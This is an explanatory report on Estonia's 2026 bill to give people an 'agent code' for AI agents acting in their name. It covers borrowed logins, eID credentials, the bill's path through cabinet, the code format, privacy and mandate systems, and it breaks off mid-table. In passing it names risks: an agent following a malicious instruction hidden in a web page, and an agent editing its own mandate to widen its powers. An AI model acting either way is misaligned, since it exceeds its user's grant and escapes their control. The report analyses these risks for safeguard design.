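# Estonia's plan for digital identities for AI agents

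## Estonia's digital identity system and the problem AI agents pose for it

Estonia plans to let people register an "agent code", a number linked to them that marks the actions software takes in their name. The government announced a broader scheme of digital identities for AI agents in June 2026. On 12 November the cabinet approved a bill to create the code by amending the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). Parliament must pass the bill before it becomes law.

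An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and uses other systems to carry out a task for someone. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), which runs the state's shared digital infrastructure, gives much the same definition in *Reason Reserve / Aruait*. Reason Reserve is RIA's project to prepare public services for agents. A chatbot can explain how to claim a deduction on an income tax declaration, but the user then fills in the form. An agent can open the tax board's portal, read the figures already there, compare them with the user's bank statement, enter the deduction and, if the user allows it, submit the declaration.

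In the Estonian Government's June announcement, *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), Prime Minister Kristen Michal named "preparing declarations" among the tasks he expects AI to take over. Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, who presented the bill, has given more everyday examples. She said people already use agents to go through their email and check bank balances and phone plans, and that agents can also find a cheap flight and book it, including the seat, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

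### The borrowed login

Most of these tasks require access to an account, which an agent now usually gets through its user's login. The user gives the agent a password, or logs in and then lets it take over the browser. After login, the website treats every click in that session as the user's.

The agent can then do whatever the user could do there, because a login doesn't specify the task the user had in mind. Someone who only wanted a draft of a tax declaration has also given the software the power to submit it, open earlier years' declarations, or change the account that receives the refund. If the software makes a mistake, or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, it does so with all the user's rights. In a post that Gizmodo quoted in *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents 'Personal Identification Codes'*, Michal objected that nobody should have to give an assistant "access to all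 of their rights, services, and data".

When an AI agent files a company's taxes through the owner's login, the Estonian tax board has no sign that an agent was involved. *Built for Delegation* (2026), an essay that Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, wrote in a personal capacity, compares this with how an accountant files. The accountant logs in under her own identity, with rights the company has granted her, so the board's system records that she is not the owner, what the owner lets her do, and when her authority ends. It records none of this for an agent using the owner's login.

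These are separate problems, because a service could learn that an agent is at work and still let it do everything its user may do. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), published in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports that the code is meant to make clear whether a person took an action or an agent took it for them. The code is also meant to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and tied to a particular person, which is much more than a label can achieve.

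Michal and Vahtras give examples but no count of how many Estonians lend their logins to software, and one of the examples fits the plan badly. Vahtras cited users who give an agent their credit card details to buy a flight as a reason for the state to regulate agents. But RIA's 2025 overview, *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem*, states that people in Estonia can do everything vital remotely with their electronic identity, with the sole exception of global online shops. A foreign airline that accepts any valid card has little reason to look up an Estonian code. The tax declaration is a much better example because the Estonian state runs the service, issues the identity and can change the rules for both.

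### The personal code

Each Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code (*isikukood*). Estonia introduced the code in 1989, and a person normally keeps the same one for life, though the state can replace it in a few cases, such as to correct an error. Before the state issues anyone an electronic identity, the Police and Border Guard Board verifies who the person is and enters them in the Population Register, where a name and a personal code form the core of the entry.

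The code is so useful because institutions all use the same one for each person. State registries, banks, pharmacies and school portals all file their records under it, as Ilves describes. If a hospital sends a pharmacy a prescription for a patient with a common name, the code shows the pharmacy which person with that name should get the medicine.

The personal code is an identifier, a name or number that identifies a particular person or thing. It does not prove that someone is that person, which requires a credential, such as an ID card with its secret key and PIN. Identifiers and credentials are easy to confuse because some countries have used one number as both. RIA's overview gives the example of the US Social Security number, which in effect works as a password because someone who can recite it may gain access to otherwise restricted data, and a leaked list of such numbers does real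 damage.

Estonia designed its code to be public, and it appears on invoices and class lists. Taavi Kotka, a former deputy secretary for IT at the economics ministry, calls it a person's digital name, and Ilves calls it "an address, not a lock". Someone who learns a stranger's code can refer to that person unambiguously but cannot open their tax records or health file, because those services require a credential.

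Ilves adds that knowing a person's code gets you "precisely nothing", which is slightly too strong. A fraudster still needs the owner's PIN, but where a login page accepts a personal code and then sends a request to its owner's phone, a fraudster who knows the code can start a login and hope that the owner enters the PIN out of habit. A recent change to Smart-ID, one of the phone-based credentials, makes this harder. In RIA's *Smart-ID+ introduced on 26 February for more secure login to state e-services*, product manager Helen Raamat explained that the important steps in starting a login now take place on the user's own device.

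### The eID

Estonia's electronic identity, the eID, consists of credentials that people use to log in and sign. They can do this with an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, and most services accept any of the three. Citizens aged 15 or over who live in Estonia must have an ID card.

All three use public-key cryptography. The user has a pair of mathematically matched keys, one secret and one public, and anyone with the public key can check that a signature was made with the secret one. The ID card keeps its secret keys on the chip, and Mobile-ID keeps them on the phone's SIM card. Smart-ID splits each secret key between the user's device and a server and never brings the parts together. A certificate, a small file signed by a state-supervised company, ties the public key to the user's identity.

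In outline, a login with an ID card goes like this:

1. The service sends the card a fresh random value.
2. The user types the PIN, and the chip signs the value with the secret key.
3. The service checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, and checks with the issuer that the certificate is still valid.
4. The service takes the personal code from the certificate and opens the account that belongs to it.

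By the fourth step, the credential is no longer needed, and the service relies on the identifier from then on. To sign a document, the user follows a similar procedure with a second pair of keys and, usually, a different PIN. Estonian law gives the resulting signature the same force as a handwritten one. Separate PINs protect against fraud, because a criminal who tricks someone into logging in still does not have their signature.

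This procedure establishes that someone with the right card and PIN was present at the start of the session, but not who or what clicks the buttons afterwards. An agent that takes over the browser after step four does not need to bypass any security check, because it is using a session the user has already opened.

A user could also give the agent the PINs. With the signing PIN and access to the card, the agent could produce signatures indistinguishable from the user's own, which would defeat a basic condition of the system. According to RIA's overview, users must keep their PINs confidential and give their card or other device to no one, as the certificates' terms of use require.

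Keeping the ID card for oneself and giving the agent Smart-ID does not help either. Estonia gives each person a single identity, and all of a person's credentials are linked to the same personal code. The tax board therefore treats a login with either one as coming from the same person, with the same rights. This is useful when people log in themselves, because someone who loses a card can use a phone instead and still have access to everything. But it also means that the existing credentials cannot provide a second identity for the same person with fewer rights, which is roughly what a user of an agent would want.

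Using the eID is a well-established habit in Estonia. According to Ilves, Estonians give more than 100 million legally binding digital signatures a year and log in with the eID nearly 500 million times. For a population of about 1.4 million, including children, that is roughly one login per person per day and more than one signature a week. Ilves gives no source for either total, so they are best read as one well-placed person's figures. RIA's accounts are consistent with heavy use but do not confirm the numbers. In its overview, RIA describes the eID as part of everything from contracts and taxes to education and health, and in its notice on Smart-ID+ it reports that most logins through the state's authentication service use Smart-ID.

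### X-tee

The third part of the system, X-tee, connects organisations. It is Estonia's data exchange layer, based on X-Road technology, and it lets information systems query one another, so the state does not have to put everything into one large database. Each registry keeps its own records. When an office handling an application needs the applicant's address, its system queries the Population Register using the applicant's personal code.

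X-tee carries several billion queries a year, and Ilves notes that the overwhelming majority already pass from machine to machine, so the Estonian state is used to software that acts without a human at the keyboard. But those queries come from known organisations that have joined X-tee and are responsible for their systems' queries. An agent that a private person uses to complete a tax declaration has no such organisation responsible for it, and it uses the web page built for people, under its user's name.

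Shared numbers and connected databases also put privacy at risk. In 1991 Hungary's Constitutional Court rejected a general personal code that authorities could use without restriction, chiefly because officials could have used it to collect a citizen's data from many databases without the citizen's knowledge. RIA responds in its overview that nobody had the technical means to monitor or prevent this in 1991, whereas Estonia now has the Data Tracker, an X-tee service for tracking the use of personal data. This safeguard works only to the extent that the records correctly identify who or what made each request. If an agent opens a file through its user's login, the record will name the user.

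RIA regards the eID and X-tee as an incomplete foundation for agents. Organisations have yet to agree on how software may act on someone's behalf, and on how each service provider (the public body or company whose system an agent uses) can verify that authority. The agent code would fill one gap by adding a second identifier to the one each person already has. Daily Baltic reports that, according to Vahtras, the code would not give an agent its own identity and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. But anyone can copy a code that only identifies, so a service that receives it still needs some proof that the software presenting it has the right to do so.

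## From the June announcement to the November bill

The plan for agent identities came out of Eesti.ai, a government programme to spread the use of AI through the Estonian economy. Michal launched it on 27 January 2026 with a group of entrepreneurs. The Estonian Government's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* (2026) sets targets of doubling the value of Estonians' work by 2035 and growing the economy by half within ten years. The first priorities were education, healthcare and security, and nothing in the launch statement concerns AI agents.

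Marlena Gołębiowska (2026) explains Michal's reasoning in *Eesti.ai*, a commentary for the Institute of Central Europe in Lublin. Estonia's population is ageing and its workforce is not growing, so the economy can grow only if each worker produces more. Michal expects AI to make that possible. Software that does people's paperwork fits this aim well, although it was not among the programme's first projects.

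### The Eesti.ai advisory board

Markus Villig, the founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt, chairs the programme's advisory board. Just before the launch, ERR News' *Bolt founder Markus Villig to head up government's AI advisory council* named four other members: Linnar Viik, who helped design Estonia's digital state, and the entrepreneurs Sten Tamkivi, Kaspar Korjus and Taavi Madiberk. Gołębiowska lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a sixth founding member.

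In *Five men and an algorithm*, Karen K. Burns (2026), a co-founder of the Estonian AI company FYMA, objected that the board had no women and no ethicist, sociologist or legal scholar. She thought it dangerous to give such a narrow group authority over policy on the country's public data. Kirke Maar, who runs the programme, then promised to enlarge the board. Three people joined at its next meeting: Anima Anandkumar, an AI researcher at Caltech; Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI; and Sirli Männiksaar, who heads Ericsson in Estonia.

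The new members include women and people with backgrounds in AI research and public policy. Gołębiowska does not describe any of them as a lawyer, although an official identity for software raises legal questions from the start, such as whose act it is when an agent submits a declaration. The board could take legal advice from elsewhere in the government.

The board has considerable influence despite having little formal power. The January statement tasked it with leading the programme and reporting to the prime minister. Gołębiowska describes it as an advisory body that works like a government committee and meets quarterly with the prime minister attending. It also chooses projects. In April it approved fifteen, each with a responsible ministry, in digital skills, business, the public sector, education, health and computing infrastructure.

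Maar works in the Government Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. Estonian World's *Estonia bets on artificial intelligence to offset demographic decline* reports that a dedicated AI team there supports the board. This gives a handful of entrepreneurs and experts a short route to the prime minister, but a plan that needs new legislation must still go through a ministry, the cabinet and the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament.

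At the launch, Tamkivi said the board would pick a few important projects so that it could achieve something significant within 18 months. Gołębiowska sees practical advantages in a government that behaves like a start-up, but she also points to the weak representation of people from outside the technology sector. Both points are relevant to the agent code, which went from a board meeting to a cabinet decision in less than five months.

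### The meeting of 17 June

None of the April projects that Gołębiowska describes concerns identities for agents. The idea became public on 17 June, when the board met at Stenbock House, the seat of the government. The Estonian Government's official account of the meeting, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), attributes the proposal to the board as a whole and does not name the member who made it.

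The board agreed that Estonia would go ahead with digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes". Michal backed the development of a solution that would let AI act for people, companies and organisations within clear limits, and in a way that others could verify and audit. At that stage, the government had not presented a finished design or a bill.

The announcement gives four examples of those limits. It should be possible to specify that an agent may only view data, may prepare a document, may draw up a payment, or may act only up to a certain sum of money. For the income tax declaration, the first would let an agent read the figures the tax board already holds, and the second would let it fill in a deduction and leave the user to submit the form.

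Michal wanted people to be able to tell whom an agent represents, what it is allowed to do and who answers for it in the end. He presented the codes as a continuation of the trust on which Estonia had built its digital state. In his best-known line, he said Estonia would become the first country to create official digital identities for agents "if we act quickly, and smartly", which was more cautious than the headline above it.

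Besides agent identities, the board discussed a test area for drones in the Gulf of Finland and the Baltic Sea, progress on AI training for the public, and a ranking of language models by how well they handle Estonian. In the announcement, this is the board's second meeting, although the January statement gave April as the planned date for the second. If the board did not count the January launch as a meeting, that would explain the difference.

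The announcement leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge whether the plan could work. Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* noted that Michal gave no start date or detail on how the system would assign responsibility. The announcement also lacks a budget, the name of a ministry to write the law, and an explanation of how the codes would relate to Reason Reserve, RIA's own project on agents.

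The missing budget is less surprising given that Eesti.ai had not published its own. At the end of May, Gołębiowska reported that the government had not yet announced the programme's full funding but had promised to do so in spring or summer. Until then, the programme was to draw on existing sources, including EU programmes and the €85 million budget of an earlier national AI plan. She added that there was little room for new spending, since the central bank expected a deficit of 4.4% of GDP in 2026 and defence spending already exceeded 5% of GDP.

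On 22 June a government spokesperson told the Spanish news agency EFE that much work remained before Estonia could issue a first code, according to *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), EFE's interview as carried by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Some coverage had made the plan sound further along. Read alone, the ERR News headline *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* could easily suggest that the codes were almost ready.

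Emerging Europe also described the agents' authority as "revocable", a word that does not appear in the government's announcement. The government may well have intended to let people withdraw an agent's powers, which would be sensible, but in June it promised only that the powers would be limited, controllable, verifiable and auditable.

### The narrower draft

By September the public language had begun to change. On 4 September Vahtras, the economy minister, published an opinion piece, *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, on the technology site TechRadar (Vahtras, 2026). According to its subtitle, the piece looks at "a registration framework for AI agents". Registration is a more modest aim than an official identity, since a register entry supplies an identifier but no credential.

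The early version of the plan would have let both individuals and companies register agents, with several agents allowed for each person. But on 26 October, Daily Baltic, summarizing a report by the public broadcaster ERR, reported that only individuals would be able to register agents at first, and only one each. The government would then assess how the system worked before considering expanding it.

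Daily Baltic does not say why or when the drafters made the change. It describes the draft that the government sent out for comment as one for individuals, so the drafters had probably narrowed the plan before the ministries saw it. If so, they did not narrow it in response to the criticism that followed.

Starting small has practical advantages. With one agent per person, the register does not have to distinguish between a user's several agents. Excluding companies means the government does not have to decide who in a company may register an agent, or what happens to the agent when that person leaves. The government could also correct mistakes in the design before many people depended on it.

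The restriction also excludes some of the plan's most useful cases. In June the government had promised a solution for companies and organisations as well as people, and companies have many routine filings that an agent could prepare. A company would now have to wait for the second stage. An owner might still try to use a personally registered agent for company business, since people in Estonia act for their companies through their own eID. The draft would have to specify whether a service should accept that, even in the first stage.

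A trial with one agent per person would also reveal little about the harder case, in which someone uses one agent for taxes and another for travel and wants to give them different powers. The trial could show whether people register and whether services can read the code, but not whether services would keep two such agents apart. Daily Baltic reports no date for the assessment and no measure of success, so it is hard to tell what result would persuade the government to extend the scheme.

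The purpose of the code had narrowed too. In June the government spoke of digital identities for agents, but by October Vahtras was saying that the codes would not give agents their own identities. Daily Baltic's summary also contains nothing about view-only access or spending limits, which the government had used as examples in June. The summary is short, and the draft may have included limits that the article left out. But the features the summary does describe, a code linked to a person and a shared register where authorities can look up whom an agent serves, would not restrict what an agent can do.

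### The consultation

Before a bill goes to the Estonian cabinet, the ministry in charge circulates the draft to other ministries for approval and invites comments from outside the government. Daily Baltic reports that no ministry had approved the draft agent code by the deadline, and that the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

The only approval that arrived on time is weak evidence of independent support, because it came from the State Chancellery. That is another English name for the Government Office (Riigikantselei), which runs Eesti.ai and supports the board where the plan began.

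Daily Baltic does not say whether the ministries that did not approve the draft rejected it, asked for changes or failed to answer in time. A late reply would be much less damaging than a refusal. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's e-government, had called the draft incomplete and potentially dangerous in 11 pages of comments, and advised the ministries not to approve it as written. Some ministries may have followed that advice, but the article does not say so.

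The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs was among those that had not approved the draft. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the ministry is also working on the Data Tracker. A code meant to show whether a person or a machine opened a file would be directly relevant to that work, so the ministry's opinion would be among the most useful.

Opinion outside the government was also divided. Деловые ведомости reports that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The critics' charge is easier to understand because Michal had tied the claim to be first in the world to acting quickly. But it does not show that the plan lacks substance, since borrowed logins are a problem whether or not a government gains publicity from solving it.

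### The cabinet's approval

The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, 17 days after Daily Baltic reported the failed consultation. Teige reports that Vahtras presented it as an amendment to the Public Information Act, which governs access to public information and the state's databases. The Act suits the scheme, which centres on a register.

The ministers who approved the bill lead the ministries that had not approved the draft by late October. Vahtras's ministry may have revised the text until the others accepted it, or the cabinet may have gone ahead despite their objections. Unresolved objections could affect the bill's prospects, because they are likely to come up again when members of parliament question the government about it.

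The descriptions from before and after the approval agree on the main points. In both, a person registers a code that distinguishes their agent's actions from their own. The core of the draft therefore seems unchanged by the consultation, but the press descriptions are too short to show whether the ministry rewrote the details Cybernetica had objected to.

This account of the approved text is based on Teige and Деловые ведомости, not on the bill itself or its explanatory memorandum, where an Estonian ministry explains the reasons for a bill and its expected costs. It does not cover when registration would begin, how much the register would cost or how far the bill has progressed in the Riigikogu since 12 November.

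On 26 November Daily Baltic reported that the government had approved amendments to the Public Information Act that would expand the Data Tracker from 22 databases to about 300, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, explained the changes, and the report does not mention AI agents. The changes appear to be separate from the bill on agents, which would amend the same Act, so news that parliament has taken up "amendments to the Public Information Act" could refer to either one.

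A bill needs three readings in the Riigikogu, and the president must then sign it into law. Estonia holds its next parliamentary election in March 2027, and bills that the outgoing parliament has not finished lapse when its term ends. Parliament therefore had a little under four months, including Christmas, to pass the agent code bill after the cabinet approved it. If the bill lapses, the next government will decide whether to introduce it again.

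## The code and the register

If the bill becomes law, individuals will be able to register an agent code, which will go into a shared register. Teige describes the code as unique, so no two people should have the same one. It is less clear which authority would issue the codes and keep the register, or what a code would look like.

The most detailed description of the design dates from August, before the press reported the narrower draft. Ilves said then that a person would apply for a "linked machine identity", a number structured like a personal code but easy to tell apart from one. It was expected at the time to start with a 9. A separate register would hold these numbers and link each one to its owner. Ilves thought companies might be able to request one too.

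Ilves wrote the essay in a personal capacity, so it is good evidence of what informed people were considering in August and weaker evidence of what the bill provides. Descriptions of the bill also include the link to an owner and the register, but it is unclear whether the bill keeps the eleven digits and the initial 9. The ministry could leave the format to a later regulation, as Estonia does with the personal code. The Population Register Act lets the interior minister set the rules for forming and issuing personal codes, according to RIA's *Eesti e-identiteedi ökosüsteem*, the Estonian version of its overview.

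### What the register would hold

The register must let the tax board find out whose agent has opened a declaration, so it must at least hold the agent code next to the owner's personal code. It must also record when each code was valid. If a user gets a new code in April and the tax board asks in June about a change that an agent made in March, the board can identify the owner only if the register still holds the old code and its dates.

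Everything else in the register is optional. It could name the software, its supplier or the model inside it. It could also list the agent's powers, or each service could keep its own list. Under the Public Information Act, a state database normally has its own regulation, which names the body responsible for it and lists the data it collects, so some of these details may appear in the regulation instead of the bill.

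In its October summary of the draft, Daily Baltic mentions only authorities among those who can query the register, but banks also file their records by personal code. A bank that received an agent code and could not look it up would not know whose account to open, unless the owner had given the bank the code beforehand.

### The format

A personal code contains some information about its owner. Take the sample code 37605030299:

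- The first digit, 3, gives sex and century: a man born in the 1900s. A woman born in that century has a 4, and people born in the 2000s have a 5 or a 6.
- The next six digits, 760503, give the date of birth, 3 May 1976.
- The three digits after that, 029, are a serial number that separates people born on the same day.
- The last digit, 9, is a check digit, which helps software catch typing errors.

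The first digits 1 to 8 cover births from 1800 to 2199, so 9 is free for another use.

To find the check digit, software multiplies each of the first ten digits by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

| Digit | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Product | 3 | 14 | 18 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

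The products add up to 108. Dividing 108 by 11 leaves a remainder of 9, which is the check digit. If the remainder is 10, which does not fit in one digit, the software repeats the sum with the weights 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 1, 2, 3. If that also leaves 10, the check digit is 0.

RIA traces the formula to Hungary's personal code and says that a mathematical flaw in it makes the check digit useless against many single-digit typing errors. The sample code shows the flaw. If a clerk types 4 instead of 3 at the start, the sum becomes 109 and the remainder 10, so the software uses the second set of weights. These give a sum of 163 and a remainder of 9, the same check digit as before, and the software accepts a code for a woman in place of the man's. With random digits, though, only about one single-digit error in fifty gets through.

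Suppose, for illustration, that the man's agent code were his personal code with the first digit changed to 9 and the check digit recalculated. The sum would rise by 6 to 114, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the agent code would be 97605030294. Anyone can do this calculation, so a correct check digit doesn't show that the state has issued the code.

Ilves does not say that the remaining digits would come from the owner's code, and copying them could not work as a general rule. A man born on 3 May 1925 and a girl born on 3 May 2025 can have the same serial number. Their personal codes would then differ only in the first digit and the check digit, and replacing the first digit with a 9 would give both of them the same agent code. The state would have to assign at least some new digits and use the register to link each agent code to its owner.

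Ilves argues for keeping the format because of how Estonian systems record the right to act for someone else. The record of an accountant's right to file for a company links her personal code to the company's registry code. An agent code in the same format as a personal code could replace hers in that record without a new kind of field.

The saving may be smaller than it looks. A program that calculates a person's age from their code would have no century to match a first digit of 9, and one that accepts only the first digits now in use would reject the code. Services would have to test their software either way.

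### What the code names

In June, much of the press took the codes to be names for individual programs. Stan (2026) described the plan that way throughout *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, and Gizmodo reported that Estonia would assign a code to "each AI agent". Ilves cites two accounts that went further, a Bloomberg headline about granting bots legal rights and a former Estonian minister's reference to the world's first official "non-human member of society".

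Ilves replies that nearly all of this coverage missed what Estonia was building. In the August design, the linked machine identity belongs to the person, and one or more agents act through it. Ilves calls this identity a digital twin of the person and asks readers whether "clone" or "linked identity" would be a better name.

Ilves reports that Taavi Kotka, the former state IT official, argues for this design because one person may use dozens of agents in a day, each in many versions, and nobody would want to register them all. In Kotka's view, one additional digital identity would be enough if it belonged to the person and any of their software could use it.

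The eleven-digit format supports Kotka's view. The first digit is 9 and another is a check digit, which leaves nine digits free, enough for a billion codes, or about 700 per resident. That is plenty if a code belongs to a person, but if every new version of every agent needed its own, someone who used two dozen new versions a day would use up 700 codes in a month.

Vahtras's statement that the codes would not give agents their own identities supports the same reading. But in the same article, Daily Baltic also reports that individuals will at first be able to register one agent each, which sounds like a number for a particular piece of software. The two readings lead to different results in ordinary use of an agent.

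The most common case is a change of model. Someone registers an agent in January to help with taxes, and in March the company behind it switches to a newer model, perhaps without telling its customers. If the code identifies the agent, someone has to decide whether it is still the same agent. A strict rule would make users register again after every update, and a lax one would leave the register describing software that no longer exists. If the code identifies the person's second identity, nothing needs to change, because the new model acts for the same person as the old one.

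The first reading works less well for a user with ten agents. If each user gets only one code, nine of the agents have none, and the user will probably go on lending them a login. The user could instead let all ten share the code, but it would then no longer identify a particular agent and would in practice be a second identity. Under Kotka's reading, all ten may use the code from the start, but if the tax board sees only the code, it cannot tell which agent changed a declaration.

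Copying an agent causes problems for both readings, but more for the first. An agent may start five copies of itself to go through five bank statements at once. A code that names one agent then refers to six running programs, unless each copy gets its own number for the few seconds it exists. A code that names the person's second identity is still correct, since all six act for the same owner. But if the user gives a copy to a spouse with the code still in its settings, the spouse's declarations will carry the wrong person's code unless keys and logins prevent it.

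The second reading is therefore better, and it mostly fits the draft's wording as Daily Baltic describes it. Individuals would register "an additional code" to distinguish themselves from agents acting for them, so "one agent each" probably means one code each. If so, the limit is less strict than it sounds, because a user could run a tax agent and a travel agent under the same code, though the two would appear to services as one agent.

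Some of the confusion comes from the word "identity". RIA's glossary notes that people sometimes use it to mean an identifier, such as a username or a personal code. The agent code gives its owner a second identity only in that loose sense. The owner still has just one identity in the strict sense of a verified entry in the Population Register, and RIA lists one identity per person as the first principle of the eID system.

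The drawback of this reading is that a code for the person leaves the software anonymous. The law article *How to Count AIs* argues that when an AI causes harm, the law must first establish which AI did it. It explains that this is difficult because AIs can copy, split and merge, and even today a "single" agent is often a group of instances running on several models. The agent code avoids the difficulty by identifying the owner instead. The tax board then knows whom to contact about a wrong deduction, but it cannot find out whether the same faulty agent has entered the same deduction for a thousand other people unless the register or the services also record what software was at work.

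### Privacy

RIA says that everyone must use the same identifier for a given person, as they do with the personal code, that no two people may share one, and that it must last. An agent code that met these requirements would be easy to use. It would also let any two services compare their records and see that the same person's agent had visited both.

How much privacy people lose depends on who receives the agent code. The tax board already files everything under the personal code, so it would learn nothing new about who the taxpayer is. But it would gain a record of which tasks the taxpayer leaves to software, and when. That record could become very detailed, since an agent can check an account every hour and few people do.

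Visitors would lose more privacy on sites that do not ask for a personal code today. A price comparison site may have only a visitor's email address, or no identifying information. If it started asking agents for their codes, it would hold a number that also appears in the visitor's bank and pharmacy records.

The site still could not link that number to a name without access to the register, provided the digits reveal nothing about the owner. This is a strong reason not to copy them from the personal code. Someone who saw 97605030294 and knew how the state had made it would learn the owner's date of birth. They could also recover the personal code in two guesses, by trying 3 and 4 as the first digit. Since personal codes are public, they might then find the owner's name. Random digits after the 9 would prevent this with almost no drawback.

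Data protection law would apply in either case. RIA classes the personal code as ordinary personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, not as specially protected data such as health records. Anyone processing it needs a legal basis, such as a public task for a public body or a legitimate interest for a private company. The agent code would almost certainly have the same status, because the register exists to connect it with a person. A company could not lawfully match codes with another company just out of curiosity, and the owner could ask to see what the company had stored under their code.

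The state could make matching technically harder, which a legal limit does not do, by giving each service a different code for the same person. Only the register would be able to connect the codes. The tax board would still recognise a returning agent, but its records would share no agent code with the pharmacy's. Ilves describes foreign digital identity schemes with a similar aim, in which people prove something about themselves and ideally reveal nothing more. Separate codes would remove the common address that Estonian systems depend on. They would achieve little for state services, which share the personal code anyway, but they would be well worth the trouble for private websites.

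The ministry will have to settle such details before the register opens. The Public Information Act has required anyone who sets up a state database to agree its technical documentation with the Data Protection Inspectorate, Estonia's privacy regulator. This would give the Inspectorate a say in how the state forms the codes and how long it keeps old ones.

RIA answers Hungary's 1991 ruling against an unrestricted personal code with two arguments besides the Data Tracker. It says that most countries use some tax or social security number that makes it just as easy to combine records, and that the need to identify people precisely has grown as the security situation has changed. Neither argument does much to justify a second lasting number. The first shows only that the problem is common, and the personal code already meets the need for precise identification.

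That leaves the Data Tracker as the main safeguard. Daily Baltic reports that Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, said it had helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. But agencies currently take part voluntarily, so owners could see who had looked up their agent code only if the new register joined. The tracker also covers access by state bodies, so it would not record two companies comparing their lists of agent codes. Even after the planned expansion, a person under surveillance would learn of the surveillance only after the proceedings had ended.

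## How limited powers would be granted and withdrawn

An agent code would let the tax board find out whose software is filling in a declaration, but not whether the owner wanted it to submit the declaration or only draft it. To learn that, the board needs a mandate, a recorded grant of authority that specifies who grants it, who receives it, which actions and data it covers (its scope) and when it ends.

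Ilves describes a mandate as a machine-readable link between two identifiers, often digitally signed by the person granting it. An agent code could replace an accountant's personal code in a mandate, but someone would still have to write the rest of the mandate.

### Mandates between people

When an accountant files under her own identity, the company's owner uses a menu in the tax board's portal to choose what she may do. Ilves says he can grant at least 191 separate permissions there for tax and customs reporting alone. An owner can therefore let an accountant handle one kind of filing but not others.

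Banks also let companies give each user of an account different powers. One user may only view the account, another may prepare payments but not send them, and only a board member may approve payments above a certain amount. The health portal has a simpler version for families, which lets adults manage an elderly parent's affairs.

Such detailed lists of permissions only help people who use them carefully. Most owners of small firms won't want to consider 191 permissions one by one, and may be tempted to grant them all to an accountant they trust. This usually does no harm because accountants have professional habits and a reputation to lose, but granting every permission to an AI agent would be much riskier.

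### Pääsuke

Each of these menus belongs to one institution, so a company that deals with five agencies may have to manage its representatives in five places. Pääsuke (Estonian for "swallow") is the state's central system for managing mandates. RIA runs it as part of the state portal, eesti.ee. Ratnik, Kinkar and Roosve (2026), in *Keskse volituste haldamise süsteemi Pääsuke jätkuarendus (eraisikupoolne volitamine)*, a legal opinion for the economics ministry, explain how it works:

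1. A service provider that has joined Pääsuke defines a set of roles, each of which covers certain actions in its own system.
2. The person granting a mandate enters the recipient's details and picks a role from the list.
3. The recipient goes to the service, which learns of the mandate through Pääsuke and lets them act for the grantor within that role.
4. The grantor can later change, suspend or withdraw the mandate.

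A grantor can also allow the recipient to pass the role on to someone else. Grantors can't write mandates in their own words, so service providers don't have to interpret phrases such as "within reason". But this also means that a grantor can't make a mandate narrower than the roles the service provider has defined. Ratnik and colleagues quote a role for e-File, the state's system for court and other proceedings, that lets its holder do everything there in a company's name. A company might well give that role to its lawyer, but it would be far too broad for an agent that only has to check for new documents.

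The e-File role excludes only the right to manage mandates. Every role for an agent should exclude that right too, because an agent that could edit mandates could extend its own.

At the time of the February 2026 opinion, Pääsuke handled mandates between companies, from companies to people and from people to companies. The ministry had commissioned the opinion because it wanted to add mandates between private individuals, so that a parent could, for example, let a child look up the parent's prescriptions. The agent code would start with individuals only, which is awkward because Pääsuke, the state's most developed system for mandates, mainly serves companies.

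Ratnik and colleagues describe RIA as a technical intermediary that passes on information about mandates through Pääsuke without checking whether they are valid. A mandate arises under civil law when the grantor declares that someone may act for them. A service provider must still decide for itself whether to rely on a role shown in Pääsuke.

### The mandate database

RIA's authority to run Pääsuke comes from the Public Information Act and a government regulation on eesti.ee, which lists a system for managing access rights among the portal's components. Neither the act nor the regulation limits the system to companies, so Ratnik and colleagues conclude that RIA may extend it to private individuals. Storing personal data needs a more specific legal basis. The Riigikogu voted on 18 February 2026 to add one to the Public Information Act, and sent the amendment to the president the next day.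 In their opinion, dated 27 February, Ratnik and colleagues assumed that the president would sign it.

The amendment creates a database with one part for mandates and another for people's consent to the state sharing their data with companies. The mandate part lets RIA check whether a mandate exists and how far it extends, and gives people one place to manage the mandates they have given and received. The law specifies some of the data stored, including each user's name and personal code, and the government can set out the details in a regulation.

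An agent code does not fit neatly into this database because its users are people acting for themselves or for a company. Ratnik and colleagues, who read the law strictly, thought that even a parent's right to act for a child needed a further amendment before RIA could process the data, because that right comes from family law and not from a mandate. By the same standard, the government should provide for agent codes explicitly. The agent code bill would amend the same Act and could easily do this, but it is unclear whether it does.

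### A mandate for a bookkeeping agent

Suppose that Mari, a sole trader who restores furniture, uses an agent for her bookkeeping. She wants it to read her invoices, draft her income tax declaration and prepare payments of up to €500. In Estonia a sole trader is legally the same person as the business, so a scheme for individuals could plausibly cover her. Her mandate might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
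|---|---|
| Who grants it | Mari, under her personal code |
| Who receives it | Mari's agent code |
| Scope: invoices | Read |
| Scope: tax declaration | Read and draft |
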